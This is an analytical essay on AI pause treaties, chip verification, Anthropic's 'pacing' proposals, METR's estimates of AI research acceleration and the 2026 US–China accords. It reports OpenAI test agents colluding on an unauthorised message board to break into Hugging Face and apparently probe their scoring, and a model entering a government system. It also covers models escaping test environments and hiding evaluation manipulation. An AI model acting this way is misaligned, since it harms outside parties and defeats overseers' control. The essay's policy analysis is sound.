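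Hidden chips are the treaty's weak point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If 1 per cent of the 3.36 million chips were in secret facilities, they could fill three clusters of that size.

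In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper, the Observatory concludes that states can probably enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. That minimum may be higher if cheats conceal their facilities. PauseAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is right at the limit of detection, because reaching it in a month would take about 10,000 chips. A cheat could reach it with about 800 chips in a year. Better training methods would also make cheating easier. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a run that once took 10,000 chips would take about 1,100 after two years.

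Scholefield and colleagues would begin overseeing the chip supply chain when the treaty takes effect, without waiting for a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips escape tracking, states need to search for hidden ones only when they join, which favours starting early. If states began counting chips only after the trigger, they would have to trace years of unrecorded sales during an emergency.

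Allowing older models to keep running makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also makes a pause harder to verify than a general halt. In a general halt, inspectors can switch everything off. Under the conditional treaty, a data centre might have to stop training one model while still running older ones for hospitals and banks, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden from permitted work on the same machines. Chips that report on their own activity could help, but Scholefield and colleagues consider hardware-based verification the least feasible of the four kinds they reviewed, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten do not weigh this kind of trade-off, since they assess only technical feasibility and leave out law, commerce and sovereignty.

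### Ending a pause

Scholefield and colleagues do not say when a pause should end, but they imply that it would end once the institutes no longer considered the risk unacceptable. In his podcast interview, Barten described a stricter condition, under which states would pause dangerous training unless researchers had conclusively solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Few researchers would claim to know what a conclusive solution looks like.

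In the imagined case, the developer retrains its model, and testers then find no interference with monitoring in 1,000 trials. This result is encouraging, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level it rules out only interference rates above about 0.3 per cent. The institutes might also suspect that the model had learned to recognise the test. If the pause covered all further development, the developer could not have retrained the model, so the treaty would need an exception for supervised safety work.

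Other proposals are a little more explicit about when restrictions could end. Cass-Beggs and others would prohibit development above their highest risk threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global halt until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, and warns that this could take decades. Neither proposal includes a test that rival governments could apply and agree on.

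*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses nuclear power to illustrate how a temporary measure can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. In the United States, building a new plant remained legal, but strict regulation helped keep nuclear capacity almost flat after 1990. The American case is the closer parallel, because a developer facing a limit of 0.002 per cent could get permission to continue in theory but not in practice. A government that foresees this may refuse to sign, or may press its institute never to make the finding.

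### Waiting for concrete harm

Scholefield and colleagues identify a political problem with their proposal. It may require the public and policymakers to see risk differently, and people may respond only after "evidence of concrete harm". They propose incident reporting as a solution, since it would bring smaller harms to public attention and might build support for a treaty. This could work only if AI causes visible but limited damage before it causes anything worse.

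When the podcast's hosts asked whether states would agree to a treaty without first suffering a Chernobyl-scale disaster, Barten said he wasn't sure. He hoped that steady, obvious improvements in AI would be enough to change opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes the related argument that US policy is likely to favour the technology industry unless large numbers of people mobilise.

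The Observatory has tracked public awareness of extinction risk from AI since December 2022. It asks samples of 300 Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI unprompted. Barten reports in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share rose from 7 per cent at the start to 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. He suspects that faster AI progress and the incidents of what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 caused the latest rise. That would fit the idea that people respond to events, but he calls the method rough, and a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

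On the podcast, Barten cited research suggesting that a new idea reaches a tipping point when 10 to 25 per cent of people hold it. Awareness has since passed 25 per cent without producing a treaty, so either the tipping point is higher or knowing about a danger is very different from demanding action on it.

Diplomatic developments have given the treaty's supporters little encouragement. Barten had hoped to promote it at the India summit of February 2026, but the organisers wanted to shift the global conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. That month, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". In July, MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) advised the two governments to exchange technical practices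 and avoid anything like an arms-control deal.

The Observatory has also worked with people who want to stop sooner. In January 2026, Barten announced that it had joined PauseAI to launch TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how close AI is to being able to take over. In 2025 he had said that he would find it hard to impose an immediate pause even if he had the power, because AI was probably not yet dangerous enough and further development had economic benefits. Commenting online as otto.barten, he later wrote that the Observatory had "campaigned a bit for a conditional treaty" but would happily sign up for an unconditional pause, and that he saw no appetite for either. He also thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to raising awareness and lobbying, since the quality of the tests was not what held regulation back. He may be right about what it takes to get a treaty signed,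 but the quality of the tests would matter once his own treaty was in force, because they would decide when a country had to stop.

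## The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's call to slow AI development

A conditional treaty is worth signing only if governments and companies change course when evidence of danger appears. Such evidence appeared in 2026 with no treaty in force, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly changed his position. In three essays published between June and November, he called for progressively tighter limits.

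### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated with each other, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

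Most earlier evidence that models might undermine human control came from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. In July, agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. The damage was small, and sceptics such as Yann LeCun have treated the year's incidents as engineering failures. They are partly right, because better isolation would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face. But the attack also required the ability to carry it out and a tendency to use that ability, and repairing a test environment would not remove that tendency.

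The case of the 700 agents shows that one bad idea can spread quickly through a large group of agents. The agents should not be counted as 700 independent pieces of evidence about how models behave, because they read the same messages and may share the same underlying model.

### June: transparency is no longer enough

A month before the incident, Amodei had concluded that AI needed stricter laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where minor items on a fixed list of requirements could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort.

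Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Under this evidence-triggered position, legislators could later use that information to write targeted, substantive rules if the risks became clearer.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. He proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

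He did not propose anything stricter. He wrote that AI might one day be more like nuclear weapons material than like aircraft, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

The condition for moving beyond transparency had always been vague. Legislators were to act once the risks had become "more definite", which nobody can measure. Amodei decided, partly on evidence from his own company's model, that this had happened. He may well have been right, but a government that disagreed could not have used any earlier statement to show that he had moved too soon or too late.

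### September: the case for slowing down

Three months later, Amodei wanted more than tests before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He called this "pacing", a term that employees of frontier companies had used in their July statement, and distinguished it from halting training or technical progress.

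In his view, a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well.

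This argument is good when applied to laboratory research but weaker when applied to institutions. Companies did not need more capable models to write the shared, audited safety protocols that the 2023 pause letter had requested. In September 2026 Amodei asked for much the same things: outside evaluators and common safety standards. If companies had set these up in 2023, the evaluators and standards would have been ready when the evidence arrived.

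Two developments had changed his mind. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second development was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had been its own.

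His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and helps assess training methods as well as finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
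- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

Amodei's estimates explain why he began with a voluntary measure. In June he had written that Congress can take several years to act. If the danger was 6 to 12 months away, a law that Congress began writing in September would come too late. But the 6-to-12-month estimate was a personal worry rather than a measurement. He based it on one incident and the pace of progress, and outsiders then had little evidence of the pace inside Anthropic.

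### What Altman and Musk promised

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within a day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment.

A few days later, Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but stressed that pacing development does not mean halting it (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

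The companies found it harder to agree on a speed. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint decision to delay products could look like a cartel. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, so a US waiver would not solve the problem in Europe. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to agree on a slowdown could also use that permission to protect their market. Having a regulator attend the talks would reduce that danger, but Amodei had asked governments only to permit them.

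By October Altman was briefing OpenAI's staff on three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The publication expected agreement on any of them to be difficult. On 30 November he called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring the gap between a model's abilities and people's, which existing tests do badly once models outscore the experts who write them.

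### How much faster AI research has become

Amodei had offered no public measurement when he wrote that AI was speeding up its own development. METR supplied one in November. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work required about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

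METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, since different ways of calculating it give different results.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
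| The same index under other reasonable choices | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

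These results partly support Amodei's claim. They confirm that progress had sped up and that AI was probably the main reason. But METR measured the change from October 2025, while Amodei dated it to the summer of 2026, and METR thought other factors had contributed to the early part of the speed-up. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to automate, so research that depends on judgement may have sped up less.

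The acceleration still surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that confidential details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research also shows others how to do it. Any public trigger based on this danger would face the same problem, since the evidence that would persuade other governments might also help their companies catch up. An official evaluator with a duty of secrecy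 could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company had been judging for months whether it was near that threshold, and METR had questioned its evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and counted one missing answer as a "no".

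In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

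The margin of error is too wide to tell whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03. A company that must act at 2 can therefore truthfully report, for some time, that nobody has shown it has reached 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

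On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not claim to have observed enough acceleration from current models.

A trigger that includes expectations gives more warning than one based only on measurements. This matters when the danger is speed itself, because a company that has already measured a dramatic acceleration has less time left to respond. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a measurement, so the company has even more discretion over when to announce it. Companies can face legal liability for misleading investors in such filings, which may have encouraged candour.

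Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because the policy's two remaining promises to delay both depend on where its competitors stand.

### November: a speed limit without a pause

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a proposed federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

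He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing the last of these, but he gave no test for that belief, so the promise has no defined trigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution are enough, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify its strategy. The company aims to lead the industry so that others copy its safety practices, but its lead also pushes them to develop AI faster.

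Landymore reports that Anthropic made two specific promises of its own. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The effect of a 14-day wait depends on how quickly one model follows another. If a company builds a new model every six months, adding 14 days to each cycle slows it by about 7 per cent. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would slow the company by about a third, and no company following the rule could complete more than 26 cycles a year. The rule therefore slows development only slightly now and would slow it most during runaway self-improvement. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because staff can use the previous model to keep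 working on the next one during the wait.

No law enforces these promises. Anthropic's promises include dates and durations, so its evaluators can check whether it keeps them. The evaluators can do the same at OpenAI once they have access, but they cannot check a general promise to slow down unless the company states a rate.

### Triggers that nobody wrote down

The first company to delay training announced the delay more than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Some critics think developers should have stopped long before that. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online post, proposes that everyone act as if they had written if-then commitments years ago. Its hypothetical commitment from 2020 would require developers to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or displayed "some degree of agentic capabilities".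 The post argues that AI models have now done all of this or come close, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on protections and companies put them in place. Even if some cases are ambiguous, it argues, a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause.

The post cites no actual commitment from 2020. From 2023, however, companies and scientists did write down triggers that resemble the imagined ones.

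| Imagined trigger from 2020 | Nearest written version | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent deception or misalignment | The Beijing red line on consistently misleading designers or regulators (2024) | No government adopted it |
| Escape from containment in a toy example | Anthropic's test for self-copying, with a 50 per cent success rate (2023) | Anthropic turned it into a prompt for more testing in 2024 |
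| Some degree of agency | OpenAI's risk levels for model autonomy (2023) | OpenAI replaced its original limits in 2025 |

The written triggers are harder to meet than the imagined ones, for good reason. A program that books a flight has some degree of agency, and researchers can construct a toy example in which almost any capable model escapes. Triggers that such cases could set off might have stopped development around 2023, when, by Amodei's account, safety researchers could learn little from the models. Hindsight also makes the imagined triggers look better than they were, because anyone writing a 2020 commitment today knows which abilities have since arrived.

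They also lack the second half of an if-then commitment, the protections that would let a developer continue. The post concedes that "we don't know what mitigations are appropriate" and would let development resume only when researchers agree. Since researchers disagree about what the danger is, the halt would in practice be open-ended. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* handled this better, because developers would analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place before resuming.

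Yet the post identifies a real problem. People get used to each new ability and move the threshold. Anthropic may have changed its self-copying test because it had learned something or because its standards had drifted, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which when a company revises a trigger as its models approach it. Companies could make this clearer by fixing a trigger for a set period and publishing the reasons for any change before they test the next model.

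The July incident also removes one of the main objections to the imagined triggers. The attack on Hugging Face was not a toy example, and it would have met a carefully written trigger about agents attacking outsiders without instructions. Nobody had agreed on such a trigger, so each company decided for itself how it should respond.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks companies should not be making that decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei can revise them whenever they get in the company's way.

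Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's invitation has no such power, and may earn a fraction of what the engineers working alongside them do. Karpf expects that some evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company and that the rest would be outmatched. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

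METR's record addresses part of this concern. METR told the public that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the company's August wording could have been more informative. It also found that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold. Andersen did nothing comparable for Enron's investors. But METR had only two and a half people working for eleven weeks to examine one of the largest AI companies, and Anthropic decided which evidence they could publish.

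Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In June, three months before Karpf's article, Amodei had asked for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. The November essay goes further, making two requests that a company seeking only light rules of its own design would be unlikely to make. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, leaving states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

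Legislators can also adopt the proposals without trusting the person who made them. They could require companies to accept embedded evaluators, have the government appoint and pay those evaluators, and set fines for obstructing them. That would answer Karpf's objection about power and most of his objection about pay. Until legislators act, METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, but it cannot make the company delay its next model beyond January.

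## The US–China incident channel and the White House accord

Within three weeks of Amodei's September essay, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would tell each other about AI incidents, and six American companies signed a voluntary White House safety accord. Neither arrangement specifies a finding that would oblige anyone to slow down.

### What the two governments agreed

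Economic officials did the groundwork. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the Washington summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, focused on creating an incident channel.

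Trump did not sound ready to negotiate limits on AI. On 24 September, hours before he received Xi, he said, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

The White House published its fact sheet late the next day, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the governments commit to holding a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meeting again by November, and to setting up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, but the Chinese government still used the term AI in its text.

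Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they had not announced who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each government should swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

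Two incidents from the summer show how much depends on the definition of "serious". In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington would have had to report both incidents if unauthorised access to an outside system counts as serious, but probably neither if an incident must damage critical infrastructure. Under either definition, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia to the June incident.

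In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The most definite result was an agreement, described by Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a worthwhile limit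 on military use of AI, but it does not restrict how companies develop the technology.

Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. Abiri wanted the governments to move on to discussing what developers must do before releasing a system.

### An accord without a trigger

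On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
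2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

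The clause on hacking responds to incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models had gone beyond their test environments. The second and third layers would also help under any later agreement, because someone has to check a company's controls before a government can rely on that company's reports.

But the accord has no trigger of the kind used in if-then commitments. According to Mascellino, a company that finds a problem must fix it, but the accord sets no capability threshold or deadline and does not require the company to stop training in the meantime. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but they included a promise to stop if risks stayed too high. At least one of the six Washington signatories, Anthropic, had already retreated from that promise, and the accord did not require it to renew the promise.

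The incident channel connects the US and Chinese governments, but the accord's auditors report to the company's board. The published descriptions include no requirement that a company tell the federal government about an incident, so Washington may have nothing to pass on to Beijing until the company chooses to disclose the incident.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

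### Why the administration prefers this to a treaty

Trump's officials have given three main reasons to avoid international limits. They want to preserve American leadership, they think existing law and the companies themselves can deal with the dangers, and they believe global rules would stifle a beneficial technology. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that the United States opposed such rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent added that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

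A voluntary accord has the clear advantage of speed. Six companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei's call to slow down made the news, whereas a treaty with China might take years. A voluntary accord can also change as quickly as the technology does.

The argument about leadership is weaker. An American lead may help against attacks by Chinese models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and being ahead of China did nothing to contain them. The accord does not cover dangers from Chinese companies, because none of them signed it. Prosecutors usually act after the harm. The threat of prosecution may make a company more careful about ordinary accidents, but it offers little protection against an irreversible disaster.

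### Agreeing when to brake

Several American writers proposed firmer deals that autumn. The most developed proposal came from Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments need only agree on warning signs and on which development steps must slow or pause when those signs appear, even if they disagree on values and on how fast AI should advance. The slowdown or pause would begin before a model acquired a catastrophic ability, when development was approaching that ability faster than safeguards could keep up.

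She suggests five signs, and a rival government would find some of them much easier to observe than others.

Unusual growth in computing power is the easiest to detect. Satellites can find large data centres, and sales records help to trace chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten showed. But a data centre may look much the same in satellite images when a company switches its existing chips from serving customers to training a new model.

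A rival could partly observe a sharp move towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities by testing public models, and it might notice attacks on its own networks. Testing would reveal nothing about models that a company keeps for internal use, and good scores on biology tests are weak evidence of dangerous ability.

Attempts to manipulate evaluations are harder to see. Foreign testers can look for them in a released model, especially one with open weights. Many leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are not, so the US could examine Chinese models more closely than China could examine American ones. A fall in detected manipulation would still be ambiguous, because the models might have become better at hiding it.

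People outside AI companies can barely see that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Even METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate the effect. Beijing would notice only that released models were improving faster, perhaps months after the change began.

Finally, a developer might adopt methods that make it harder for people to see what its systems are doing. A rival would probably need an inspector or a whistleblower to find out. But because developers choose their methods, the two governments could ban the worst ones outright instead of treating their use as a warning.

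Computing power, the sign outsiders can observe best, is therefore weak evidence of danger, while the signs that give stronger evidence require access to the companies. Wagman accepts that embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed are only part of the solution, because they work inside a company and do not reassure a rival state. She also puts no figures on her signs, so negotiators would have to decide what counts as "rapid" growth or a "sharp" movement, and how to measure whether safeguards are keeping up.

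Wagman does not expect perfect verification, but she wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that each side prefers to comply. Suppose a government gains 100 units if it cheats successfully and loses 300 if it is caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent, which inspectors might achieve. But Trump has said, "Whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News reports in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government that valued victory at 10,000 units would cheat unless the chance of detection was above 97 per cent. Wagman's scheme therefore depends less on trust than on whether both leaders believe that the winner of the race could lose control of its AI.

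### Pacing and pressure

Two weeks before the summit, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz proposed a more modest start in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They wanted the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore other joint projects, to create room for keeping AI under human control. The summit created a forum for such talks, and Bessent's planned exchange on testing would cover some of the sharing. The governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an urgent safety concern, and any trigger would need that definition.

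Neither plan gives China a strong reason to accept a deal that preserves America's lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) think Beijing will refuse any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to restrict, but recent events show how difficult it is to use them to put pressure on China. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A restriction already in force is useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to lift it in exchange for something, and there is no sign that it offered to. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip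 it may still buy, because it was building its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the pressure could work for some time, but each new restriction gives China another reason to stop depending on American suppliers. Chinese commentators make the same prediction, according to Asia Times (2026).

### What Beijing wants

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about controlling AI. At the Washington summit he said AI must always remain "under human control", and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. In July he had called for shared international rules and technical standards.

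That November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China wants to leave AI exactly where it is. But it does not commit the government to anything, and none of these statements includes an offer to slow Chinese developers.

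Beijing also cares about who makes the rules. After the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). China would probably see a trigger designed in Washington and backed by chip controls as another way to hold it back.

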